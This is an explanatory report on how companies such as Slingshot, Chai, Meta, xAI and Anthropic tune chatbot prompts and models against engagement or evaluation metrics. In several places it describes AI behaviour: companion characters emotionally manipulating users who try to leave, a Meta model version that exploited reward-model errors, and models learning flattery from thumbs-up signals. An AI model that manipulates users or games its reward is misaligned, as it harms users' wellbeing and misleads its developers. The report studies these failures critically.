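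For the second reason, they cite *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026), which sorted Ash users by their pattern of use. About 52% were "Early Dropouts" and 1.6% were "Power Users". The study measured depression with the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item questionnaire. Only 298 people completed it both at the start and after three weeks, and those who used Ash more reported greater improvement. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 23,813 users, using depression scores predicted by a model. The predicted scores fell by 0.54 standard deviations among Power Users and by 0.13 among Early Dropouts.

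This gap doesn't show that using Ash more makes people get better. Power Users may have more motivation or free time, and people who feel the chatbot helping have a reason to continue. Retention works as a proxy only if a prompt that brings back someone who would otherwise have left also improves that person's health. Wolfe and colleagues caution against using session counts as a primary measure of engagement, because different outcomes were associated with different aspects of use.

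The predicted scores would be especially unreliable for comparing prompts. If a model estimates depression from what users write, a prompt that discourages talk of deeper feelings could lower the estimate without making anyone less depressed.

A randomised trial of another chatbot gives the most direct evidence on whether using a chatbot more leads to more recovery. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, recruited 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression. For six weeks, participants had either the chatbot app Limbic Care or a digital workbook that taught the same course. The app group opened their materials 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on them, but anxiety and depression fell by about the same amount in both groups.

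Within the app group, people who chose to use its guided sessions had larger reductions in anxiety. An observational study of the app alone would have found this correlation but missed that the app had no overall advantage. The trial compared two products, not two prompts, and a workbook may do more good per minute than a chat. Even so, it shows that people can use a product far more without getting any more relief. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, so they had no incentive to play down its benefits.

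Ash's pilot study also complicates the case for tuning on retention. Hull and colleagues followed 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms and found large average improvements, but 57% fell into a group they called non-responders. Heavier use was associated with greater improvement only in the other two groups. Among non-responders, those who used Ash on more days, for longer or with more words had slightly worse changes in depression. This isn't evidence that Ash harmed them, because the researchers formed the groups partly by how depression changed, and people may talk more when they feel worse. But a prompt that persuaded more non-responders to return would raise retention with no sign that it helped them.

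Average symptoms in the pilot were still lower after a year, although only 35% of participants used Ash at all in the last six months. People who stop using Ash may therefore already have got what they needed. This makes monthly retention a less reliable measure of benefit than next-day retention, because hardly anyone recovers from depression in a day.

Some evidence does favour measuring return visits. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new Ash users for four weeks. Those who were active on more days reported better sleep, relationships and life satisfaction at the end, after adjusting for their starting levels. The number of messages they sent predicted none of these outcomes. If Slingshot has to choose a measure of use, counting return visits is probably better than counting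 messages.

However, the relationship was weak. Ten extra active days were associated with about 0.27 points more life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and no measure of use explained more than 1.2% of the remaining variation in how people were doing. The study had no control group and included only people who were still answering surveys in week 4. It therefore provides little evidence about people who leave after one day, who count as failures under next-day retention.

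Van Swearingen and colleagues, two of whom work for Slingshot, suggest that purpose-built models can be optimized for better functioning away from the app "rather than pure engagement", which they call the usual target for general-purpose models. That may describe how Slingshot trains Ash's weights, but the loop that chooses Ash's prompt uses an engagement measure, with safety and sycophancy checks but no measure of functioning.

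Studies of other chatbots suggest that the pattern of use matters as well as the amount. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) reports a survey of 112 users of an app called Mental. People with short sessions spread evenly over time had an average depression score of 10.6 out of 24, compared with 3.5 for people with longer sessions in clusters. The survey can't show whether the pattern of use or the depression came first, and distressed people may well check in more often. But regular brief visits would score well on a retention measure. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a review, says most studies link strong engagement to good outcomes, though it also describes a group of "efficient engagers" who used a chatbot less than others and had greater reductions in stress.

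Adoption is the strongest of Slingshot's three reasons for using retention. A chatbot that nobody opens twice won't help many people, and a new company has to fix that first. But this argument justifies using retention only for a while, and Zhu and colleagues don't say when Slingshot should stop. They accept that retention is only a convenient stand-in for the outcomes they care about. They argue that symptoms change too slowly to be used to test every edit, so someone has to evaluate the whole system from time to time.

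Such a test looks feasible. Slingshot could also answer this question with the permanent control group it ruled out, by sending both groups the PHQ-9 after six weeks. About 1,600 completed questionnaires per group would be enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, and Ash has had more than 100,000 users. People who had stopped using Ash might not reply, so Slingshot would have to work hard, or pay, to reach them.

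### Criticism of Ash and Slingshot's replies

Critics have focused more on whether Ash is safe and effective than on how Slingshot selects its prompt. Thomas Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, wrote in MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) that the evidence that mental-health chatbots work "is still thin" and the concerns about safety "overwhelming". But Slingshot AI's announcement of Ash's launch names Insel as its clinical advisor and quotes his praise for the product.

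The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, by another consultant to the company, makes similar points about an earlier version of the pilot. The pilot had no control group, some participants were also taking medication or seeing a therapist, and about half improved little or not at all. The writer also worries that people will reach for the app after every difficult thought instead of learning to cope. The pilot reassured him somewhat, because users tended to gradually stop using the app once they felt better. He thinks the outcome depends on what a company has an incentive to build, and a loop that rewards next-day returns is one such incentive.

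Regulators have also limited where people can use such products. Slingshot withdrew Ash from the United Kingdom over concerns that it might break the rules there, Aguilar (2026) reported for the health news site STAT. Illinois and Nevada banned therapy chatbots in the summer of 2025, according to The Star's *Are AI therapy chatbots safe to use?* (2025).

Slingshot has mostly replied with studies. ClearHealthCosts (2026), which notes a "great deal of skepticism" about AI therapy, reports that the company cited a study of 300 users as evidence that Ash helps people and won't lead those with serious conditions astray. This was apparently the pilot, which can't support the claim about serious conditions because Hull and colleagues excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026),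 a newer survey, asked Ash users to compare their mental health with six months earlier. Their recollections are a poor substitute for a control group, because people who feel helped are more likely to keep using Ash and to remember an improvement.

The strongest safety evidence comes from a test with simulated patients. An AI model played people with conditions such as psychosis or mania who wanted, for example, approval for a risky plan. Across 90 conversations, Ash's model averaged 1.39 for concerning behaviour (lower is safer), while the median of nine widely used models was 4.48. But Hull and colleagues tested the model without its production system prompt, so the result doesn't cover the instructions that the retention loop rewrites.

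## Companion apps that tune characters for engagement

Return visits are close to being the goal of a companion app, whereas Slingshot treats them as a stand-in for recovery. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes such a chatbot as a product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship instead of a task. Some laws now define these products as a separate category. People use them for role-play, romance and company, so the companies have no right answers to score and mostly measure how much people talk and whether they come back.

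Chai, a companion app that launched in 2021, and Meta, which offers AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, have both described their selection methods in some detail. Chai selects among replies, models and user-written characters, while Meta retrains its model about once a month. Neither relies mainly on editing one system prompt.

### Chai's best-of-four method

In 2023, Chai's chatbot ran on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Chai used a version fine-tuned on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made the replies bland. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company then made the chatbot more engaging without changing its weights again. For each message from a user, the chatbot generated four candidate replies. A much smaller reward model scored them, and the user saw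 only the winner. If $S$ is the set of four candidates, the user received

$$r^* = \underset{r \,\in\, S}{\arg\max}\ P(y = 1 \mid r, \text{conversation so far}),$$

where $y = 1$ means that the reply was engaging.

Chai inferred engagement from what users did after each reply. Under one label, a reply succeeded if the user sent at least two more messages, so the last two replies before someone left counted as failures. Under another, a reply failed if the user pressed the button for a different one. These signals were more plentiful than star ratings. Chai wrote in a blog post about the method that it served over 70 million replies a day, and that users retried about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%. The ratings were also less informative, because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars.

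The researchers tested three reward models against the plain chatbot for 30 days, on separate groups of at least 10,000 new users. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
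| The user doesn't retry the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These changes are relative, like Ash's. The largest gain in retention is nearly seven times its margin of error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-J was a weak model even at the time, and picking the best of four replies probably helps most when many of the replies are poor.

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Perhaps it favoured replies that dragged out a chat people were already tiring of, whereas a retry is a fairly clear sign that a reply was bad. Chai's usual procedure could have missed the versions that retained users better. The company normally tested a new reward model on conversation length for about 12 hours, and ran a 30-day test only if the model beat the previous best. If the "keeps talking" version had been the previous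 best, neither of the other two would have qualified for the longer test.

Generating eight candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 6.9% but doubled the cost of running the chatbot. One extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%, and Chai stayed with four candidates. All of this comes from the company's own paper about its product. The paper was evidently unfinished, since it has "X%" in place of one of its results.

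### A 30-day test cut to three hours

A company that waits 30 days for each result can't try many ideas. In Latent Space's early 2025 interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder William Beauchamp said the company had cut this wait to "something like three hours". A team of about five AI researchers could then test at least 100 models a week, up from about three.

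Chai got this speed by measuring something else. It shows users two replies from different models and asks which is better. Beauchamp said that about 5,000 replies give an accurate signal, though elsewhere in the interview he spoke of 5,000 users. Chai turns the results into an Elo score, a rating system from chess. In its standard form, the chance that version A beats version B depends on the gap between their ratings:

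$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

Five thousand comparisons measure this preference well. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 0.7 percentage points, so a version that wins 52% of the time is almost certainly preferred. But when a company tests so many versions, luck tends to inflate the top one's win rate, an effect known as the winner's curse. Among 100 identical versions, the luckiest would on average appear to win about 51.8% of the time. Chai could check for this by testing the winner for another three hours.

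It is harder to know whether the preferred version also keeps more users. There seems to be no public figure for how well an Elo score predicts day-30 retention. Chai said in a June 2025 press release that its training methods improve both, but that doesn't mean models with higher scores usually have higher retention. Comparing two replies can't show whether a character remembers last week's conversation or whether its jokes become tiresome after ten days. In the 2023 results, the quicker measure also ranked the three versions in the wrong order.

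Beauchamp recognizes part of the problem. He said he could make any model 20% funnier just by training it to swear, and wondered whether such gains are superficial. Even so, he prefers human choices to automated tests, because automated tests are a step further from what users want. Chai has run both kinds of test, so it could settle the question by using its own records to check whether the Elo and retention rankings of a few dozen models match.

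The company's stated goal has also changed. The blog post on the 2023 method calls day-30 retention its "north star metric". In a white paper, Chai (2024) used that term for engagement, which it calculated from screen time, and conceded that the measure was noisy. A year later, Beauchamp called Elo "a fantastic north star". Chai may still check its winners against retention, but a researcher who gets a score after three hours will naturally work to raise it. Beauchamp described outside developers doing this, submitting one theory after another until the score went up.

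Prompts can go through the same loop. Beauchamp said the three-hour cycle had let Chai perfect techniques including prompt engineering, and Chai's *Applied Research* page lists it with several kinds of training. Neither gives an example of a prompt that Chai kept or dropped, so all the documented cases involve models or ways of choosing replies.

Chai also blends models. *Blending Is All You Need*, a 2024 paper, reports 30-day tests in which a blend of three fairly small models competed with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Beauchamp explained that in the simplest version of blending, Chai sends each request to one of the models at random, for example a clever one or a funny one. A character's next reply can therefore come from a different model, while its written description stays the same.

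According to the page for MLST's *Blurring Reality*, a podcast episode that Chai sponsored, one in five of the company's experiments succeeds. One that failed was a voice feature. Beauchamp's team spent three months on it, but an A/B test showed no change in any measure. He attributed this to low use. Roughly one user in seven tried the feature, for about a seventh of their time, so it affected only 2% of what people did in the app.

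### Characters that users write

Irvine and colleagues distinguish a chatbot from a character, which is a chatbot prompted to respond as someone in particular. During Chai's experiments, users in every group could choose among many characters while the company was selecting the system that generated the replies.

Chai came to this arrangement by trial and error. Beauchamp first wrote bots himself, including one for news and one for recipes, and hardly anyone used them. His sister then made a therapist bot, and the next day he found 20 people spending an average of 20 minutes with it. His later guesses about what people wanted were no better (nobody wanted to talk to his Kanye West bot), so he let users create their own characters by writing a prompt and choosing a name and a picture. They made a playground bully to argue with and romantic types that he hadn't known existed.

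This is a selection loop with far more candidates than a product team could write, because users create the characters. A recommender system, like the one that selects YouTube's suggested videos, affects which characters other users find and try. Beauchamp described a cycle in which more users lead to better recommendations and more characters, which attract more users. If the recommender favours the characters that people talk to for longest, a possessive girlfriend character could spread through the app without anyone at Chai writing her or deciding to promote her.

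Chai has said little about how it ranks characters. Its 2024 white paper describes a recommender, but that recommender chooses which model should answer. It scores the model and the conversation on qualities such as role-play and creativity, multiplies the matching scores and adds the results. For example, a model that scores 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 gets 0.49 for a conversation that scores 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. The white paper presents this as a design still to be worked out and leaves open which user signals to optimise. Chai may rank characters in a similar way or by something as simple as popularity.

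Beauchamp credits user-written characters with widening the app's appeal far beyond the 1% of people whose wishes he had worked out himself. But when an interviewer asked whether Chai should rank models separately for role-players and people seeking therapy, he said that preferences are strongly correlated and that optimising for everyone at once works very well. Both could be true if people want different characters but agree on what makes a good reply. Someone who uses a character as a therapist is the most likely exception, because the reply that most users find entertaining may not be the one that person needs.

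He was also relaxed about gates. Chai has used automated evaluations, including one for safety, to get past specific obstacles, but he said it no longer needed the safety evaluation within a month because it had dealt with the issue. Slingshot, by contrast, checks every candidate prompt for Ash. A company can learn little about a new model from an earlier model's passing result, especially when it tests 100 models a week and users keep adding characters.

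Chai's Persona feature reached users in May 2026. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes it as a profile that a user writes, with a name, appearance, personality and preferences, which the app applies across chats. It resembles ChatGPT's custom instructions more than a character designed by the company. Users had long been asking for it, and according to Cubbins, Beauchamp had announced it on Reddit in April, with testing due within a week and a full release within four weeks.

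Most of the hundreds of replies to that announcement were about a separate experiment, in which Chai had begun hiding messages more than 14 days old without a notice in the app. People were losing stories they had been building for a year, and some said they were cancelling subscriptions. At first Beauchamp promised only to find a way to show them more of their messages. By April 30 he was calling a fix his "top priority" and promising it within days, as PiunikaWeb reported. In this case complaints seem to have decided the matter before any 30-day figure could have come in, much as they did for ChatGPT in April 2025.

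Chai has grown a good deal since the interview. In July 2026, Chai (2026) claimed annual recurring revenue of $100 million and said its app was going through Apple's App Store review.

Much less is public about Character.AI, Chai's larger rival, where users also write the characters. Beauchamp believes that its founders copied Chai, but he offered only the resemblance and the timing as evidence. No comparable account exists of its tests or how it ranks characters, and Meta's researchers describe its methods as opaque. Its long conversations therefore don't prove that it selected characters for conversation length. On October 12, 2026, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It planned a court-supervised sale and said it would wind the platform down if no bid allowed the platform to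 continue.

### Meta's retraining cycle

Meta also lets users create and share characters, but it improves them by changing the underlying model's weights. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model based on Llama 3.1, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The first seven came before the public launch in July 2024. Meta then deployed the other eight and A/B tested each for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one.

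Each cycle begins with conversations from the current version. Trained annotators compare replies and pick the more engaging one, and Meta trains reward models on their choices. It then fine-tunes the chat model and applies reinforcement learning. The best candidate goes through automated safety tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, before it reaches live users.

Seven of the eight deployed versions raised engagement, which Meta measures by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which a user was active, and depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Nie and colleagues don't define activity more precisely. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

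Depth is hard to interpret because the new model can change which users are counted. Suppose 40 users send 50 messages each, and a better model attracts 10 more who send 10 each. Average depth falls from 50 to 42, although nobody is talking less. Average depth can also rise without anyone talking more, if a new version drives away its lightest users. Breadth is the safer measure because it includes everyone in the group.

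Some of the gain came from pictures, not from how the characters talk. In the ninth version, Meta let users request pictures during a chat, which raised breadth by 1.7%. In the tenth, the model began sending pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for a further 2.1% rise.

The twelfth version was the one clear failure. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The version also used far more emoji. Nie and colleagues conclude that the training had exploited errors in the first reward model instead of improving the conversation.

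Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. This check is unusual because a candidate can fail it by scoring too well on the measure it was trained to raise. The exact threshold is based on a single bad version, but the idea is sound, and Chai could apply it to any model whose Elo score jumps.

Meta also tried using user behaviour as a direct reward but decided against it. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to favour flattery. Meta's earlier experiment with "love" reactions had the same problem. In CharacterFlywheel, Meta uses two such signals, thumbs-ups and whether the user replies within ten minutes, only to help choose training examples.

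Retraining changed how the characters behaved as well as how long people stayed. Positive replies rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy ones fell from about 25% to under 18%. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so each user-written prompt has more control over how its character behaves, whether it describes a kindly grandmother or a jealous boyfriend. The model also became somewhat worse at other tasks. By the seventh version, it solved 50.5% of problems on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from.

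Meta trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on older prompts. The copy trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. A company that retrains more often therefore gets more rounds of training, and each round probably works better because its data is fresher.

Nie and colleagues say the characters are meant for entertainment, social connection and wellbeing. They measure engagement, safety and style, but not whether people felt better or had more of a social life after a month with the characters. Some weak studies did link using Ash to benefits.

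### Replies to a goodbye

An app can hold a user's attention by making it harder to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper, Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations across six popular apps, end each one with a farewell, and record the app's reply.

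On five of the apps, an average of about 37% of replies used some form of emotional manipulation. Some characters acted hurt or asked why the user was leaving so soon. Others offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie they had just taken, and a few role-played grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellbeing product called Flourish, never used these tactics, so they are evidently not inevitable in a companion app.

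The researchers then ran experiments with 3,300 US adults, who received either a plain farewell or a manipulative one. Manipulative replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is for the most effective tactic, and the base is low because most people send little or nothing after an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment.

In a final experiment, people who saw these tactics were also more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. Clingy or coercive replies drew the strongest negative reactions. People often keep using products they complain about, so these stated intentions may not match what they would do. Still, the results suggest that a test of day-30 retention might reject a guilt-tripping character that a test counting messages per session would probably keep.

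The experiments show the effects of such replies, but not that any company selected for them. The replies could also come from training on novels, which contain many scenes in which a lover begs someone to stay, or from a user who wrote a clingy character on purpose.

In principle, Chai's 2023 method would have encouraged these replies. Under its "keeps talking" label, a polite goodbye that ended the conversation counted as a failure, and a hook that drew two more messages counted as a success. Hearts at Meta had the opposite effect, producing a chatbot that said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps, at 13.5%, while Talkie and PolyBuzz, which have published much less about their methods, were both above 55%. Chai had changed its models and its main test by 2025, so its low rate doesn't show that the older method avoided manipulation.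 But it does show that a company's selection rule can't be reliably inferred from its characters' behaviour.

### Engaging and neutral voices

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested the effects of a persona more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging, expressive voice. They also varied whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

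The engaging voice did not leave people worse off than the neutral voice or text. Both voices at first looked slightly better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot most, especially with the neutral voice. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent overall. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have led people to use it more.

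This offers limited reassurance about a lively manner. Participants were asked to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and on average they did little more than that, whereas Beauchamp puts a typical Chai session at 90 minutes. The daily minimum also makes the trial a poor test of whether an engaging persona brings people back, which is what a companion app would select for. In addition, both voices belonged to an assistant, and neither claimed to love the user.

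### Ani's instructions

In July 2025, xAI launched Ani, an animated anime-style character in the Grok app. According to instructions that users extracted and news outlets published soon afterwards, xAI told the model that it was the user's girlfriend, "CRAZY IN LOVE" and in a codependent relationship, and that it should be extremely jealous and possessive. The app also kept a relationship level that rose when users talked to Ani in ways she liked, and higher levels unlocked more revealing outfits.

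Ani's extracted instructions are public, but the process that produced them isn't, whereas Chai has described its selection process without showing which personas came out of it. If the extracted instructions are accurate, someone at xAI asked for jealousy, so it didn't emerge by accident from a search for higher retention. The relationship level seems designed to keep people talking, but no published test compares Ani with a less possessive version, and it isn't known whether xAI ran one.

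Ani's effect on users is equally uncertain. The Harvard experiments give some reason to expect that a jealous character would keep people longer when they try to leave, but annoy many of them. Those results may not apply to users who chose a jealous girlfriend, as some of Ani's users presumably did, because the participants in the experiments hadn't made that choice.

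## A length limit in Claude Code that passed its tests and did harm

People use a companion app for the conversation itself, but programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, mostly want working code, which they can often check by running it. The user describes a task, and Claude reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes. Each of these actions is a tool call. Between calls, Claude usually writes a little about what it has found and what it will do next.

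In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make Claude write less. Its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordier than its predecessor, which Anthropic said made it smarter on hard problems. As one of several remedies, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt instructing Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". As worded, the exception covered only final responses, so Claude had no explicit permission to exceed 25 words between tool calls, even when working on a difficult bug.

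Anthropic shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16 and removed it on April 20, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic hasn't explained how a limit on prose made the code worse. The text between tool calls probably also serves as working notes, because a language model works from everything written so far. Suppose Claude is about to change a function and finds four places that each depend on it in a different way. It can hardly describe all four in 25 words, so it may overlook one when it makes the edit. The line may not have affected the separate text in which Claude reasons before it acts, which could explain why the drop was small.

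### Why weeks of testing missed the problem

Anthropic's pre-release evaluations showed no regressions, but they were too narrow. If most of the tasks were short, for example, Claude would rarely have needed notes.

A small loss is also hard to measure. Suppose Claude completes 80% of tasks without the line and 77% with it. With 500 tasks per version, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so a test would often miss the loss. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,900 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

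Anthropic doesn't give the size of its evaluations or say whether "3%" means percentage points. The drop appeared in only one of the broader evaluations, so it could be due to chance, though finding it in two models makes that less likely. Removing the line had almost no downside, so Anthropic didn't need to be certain the drop was real to justify it.

Anthropic employees who used Claude Code at work didn't catch the fault either. Many had a version for testing new features instead of the public one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* lists this among the reasons for the failure. Anthropic also said that the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", which it didn't identify. A test of the line without those changes could have missed the harm.

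### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic found the harm by ablation, the method xAI used on Grok's prompt. If $f(P)$ is the evaluation score with the full prompt $P$, and $f(P \setminus \{i\})$ is the score without line $i$, the measured effect of that line is

$$\Delta_i = f(P) - f(P \setminus \{i\}),$$

and a negative value means that the line does harm.

This method tests each line only with all the other lines present. Suppose line A limits the length of text between tool calls, and line B forbids Claude to write planning documents unless the user asks. Claude Code's prompt once included a rule like B, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The invented scores below show two ways A and B could interact.

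| Lines in the prompt | Score if either line is enough to do harm | Score if only the pair does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
| A only | 77 | 80 |
| B only | 77 | 80 |
| A and B | 77 | 77 |

If either line alone is enough to do the harm, the score stays at 77 when testers remove only A or only B. Testers who ablate one line at a time therefore see no problem with either, and they discover the three lost points only if they remove both.

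If the two lines do harm only together, removing either one leaves Claude a place to plan and brings the score back to 80, so ablation detects the problem. But if a team had tested each line alone before shipping both, both tests would have passed. Anthropic's case looks more like this one, since the line did harm in combination with other changes and ablation found it.

Testing every pair of lines soon becomes impractical. Testing a 40-line prompt takes 40 tests if one line is removed at a time, but 780 if every pair is removed. In June 2026, Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), a collection that outsiders extract from the program, contained more than 500 pieces of text, which make more than 124,750 pairs, though many of the pieces apply only in certain settings.

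Users also add their own instructions. In *Claude Code now audits your instructions for old prompting habits*, Vonk (2026) counted 9,715 words in the three instruction files that load whenever he works on his website. He had written most of the instructions because something had gone wrong. Anthropic can't test its prompt against every user's instruction files.

### Complaints about three different faults

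Users had been complaining since early March, so the first complaints can't have been about the length limit. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, after users reported that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users then said Claude Code felt less intelligent. On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The two faults affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

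Anthropic says it reversed the first change on April 7 and fixed the bug on April 10, both before it added the length limit. However, Anthropic (2026) lists an April 22 change that raised the default effort from medium to high for Pro and Max subscribers using Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. This suggests the earlier reversal hadn't reached them, and some had the lower effort and the length limit at the same time.

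Users were also unlikely to identify the new line. It arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who noticed shorter replies could reasonably blame the model. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists dozens of changes for that day but not the length limit. In late May, five weeks after Anthropic removed the line, The Closing Window's *Opus 4.7 is Terse* (2026) still described Claude's explanations as hard to follow and attributed this to the model.

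InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found instructions to be brief still in the prompt after the revert, and got better results by countering them with a script. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the user quoted instructions such as "short and concise", not the 25-word limit, and Anthropic hadn't said it would remove every request for brevity.

A loss of three percentage points is too small for one person to notice. A developer who gives Claude 20 tasks a day would average about 15.4 successes instead of 16, while luck alone typically moves the daily count by nearly two. Larger changes in behaviour are easier to spot. Zechner (2025) wrote in *cchistory* that, as a heavy user, he noticed prompt changes because Claude began to use its tools differently, and he built a tracker to compare versions. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted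 from researching first to editing first, with shallower reasoning. Her finding fits the lower effort and the lost reasoning better than it fits a cap on visible text.

Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the effort change, 15 to fix the bug and 4 to remove the length limit, according to its own dates. It probably removed the length limit fastest because it was already investigating. Anthropic thanked users for enabling it to find all three problems, but for the length limit, their main contribution was apparently to start the search that led to the ablations.

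Complaints also help only if the company believes them. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. Anthropic's evaluations hadn't reproduced the problems, which presumably made the complaints easier to dismiss. Some users suspected the company was trying to save computing power. Shorter replies would do that, but Anthropic denies deliberately making its models worse.

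### The promised controls and their cost in speed

After the investigation, Anthropic announced several controls. It gave no durations, so the costs in the table are estimates.

| Control | Likely cost in speed |
|---|---|
| A broad set of evaluations for each model, on every prompt change | Hours of waiting for coding tasks to finish, plus the computing |
| Continued ablations | No delay if they run in the background, but a long one if each release has to wait for them |
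| Tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes | The time a reviewer takes to read the change |
| Limiting lines meant for one model to that model | Little per change, but staff have several prompts to maintain |
| More staff using the exact public version | No direct delay, though fewer people try unreleased features |
| Soak periods | Days or weeks, as the company chooses |
| Gradual rollout | Days between the first users and the last |

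A soak period is a fixed wait during which a change runs with limited exposure, so that slow or rare problems have time to appear. In a gradual rollout, the company releases the change to a small share of users, then to more in steps. Anthropic promised both only for changes that might make Claude less capable, so they apply only when someone suspects that a change could do that. The length limit would probably have qualified, because the company already believed that wordiness helped on hard problems.

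The line had passed weeks of internal testing, so waiting longer would not have been enough. The broader evaluations revealed the harm. A soak period is also hard to combine with frequent releases. Anthropic released nine versions of Claude Code between April 13 and April 18, so a line held for even a week might ship in a prompt quite different from the one it was tested in. The last round of evaluations should therefore use the exact prompt that users will get.

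A gradual rollout would have harmed fewer users, and choosing them at random would also have given the company a comparison group. But the company would still have needed to know whether Claude's code was any good, and on live tasks it usually has only indirect signs, such as ratings or whether the user asks for the same thing again.

Strict controls would also rule out an emergency edit like the one OpenAI made on that Sunday night in April 2025. A sensible exception is to let staff restore a previous prompt at once, since they already know how it behaves, while still testing new wording more slowly.

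### A shorter prompt

The best public evidence about whether Anthropic kept its promises is an interview with two members of the Claude Code team, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Thariq Shihipar said that the system prompt has a code owner, who must approve any change to it. Cat Wu said that the team uses external evaluations and a larger internal set, and that each model now has its own prompt. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that an edit improved the product, she said no.

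This supports the promises about evaluations and model-specific lines. There seems to be no public record of a prompt edit going through a soak period or a gradual rollout. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps but not for Claude Code, so outsiders can't easily check whether one has.

By July 2026, Anthropic had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Older models kept the full version. In transcripts of its staff's sessions, the company had found requests containing both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so.

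Many of the deleted lines were strict rules. One barred comments in code by default and limited any comment to one short line. The new prompt has an instruction to match the surrounding code. A later instruction to be brief also sets no numerical limit. Its wording, according to Tech Dev Notes, is "cut narration, keep substance".

Cutting so many lines at once tests their combined effect, which removing them one at a time can't do. But "no measurable loss" only rules out losses large enough for the evaluations to detect, and the length limit had also shown no regression at first. OpenAI's experience makes the result more believable. According to guidance Willison quotes, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests and cut costs by at least a third.

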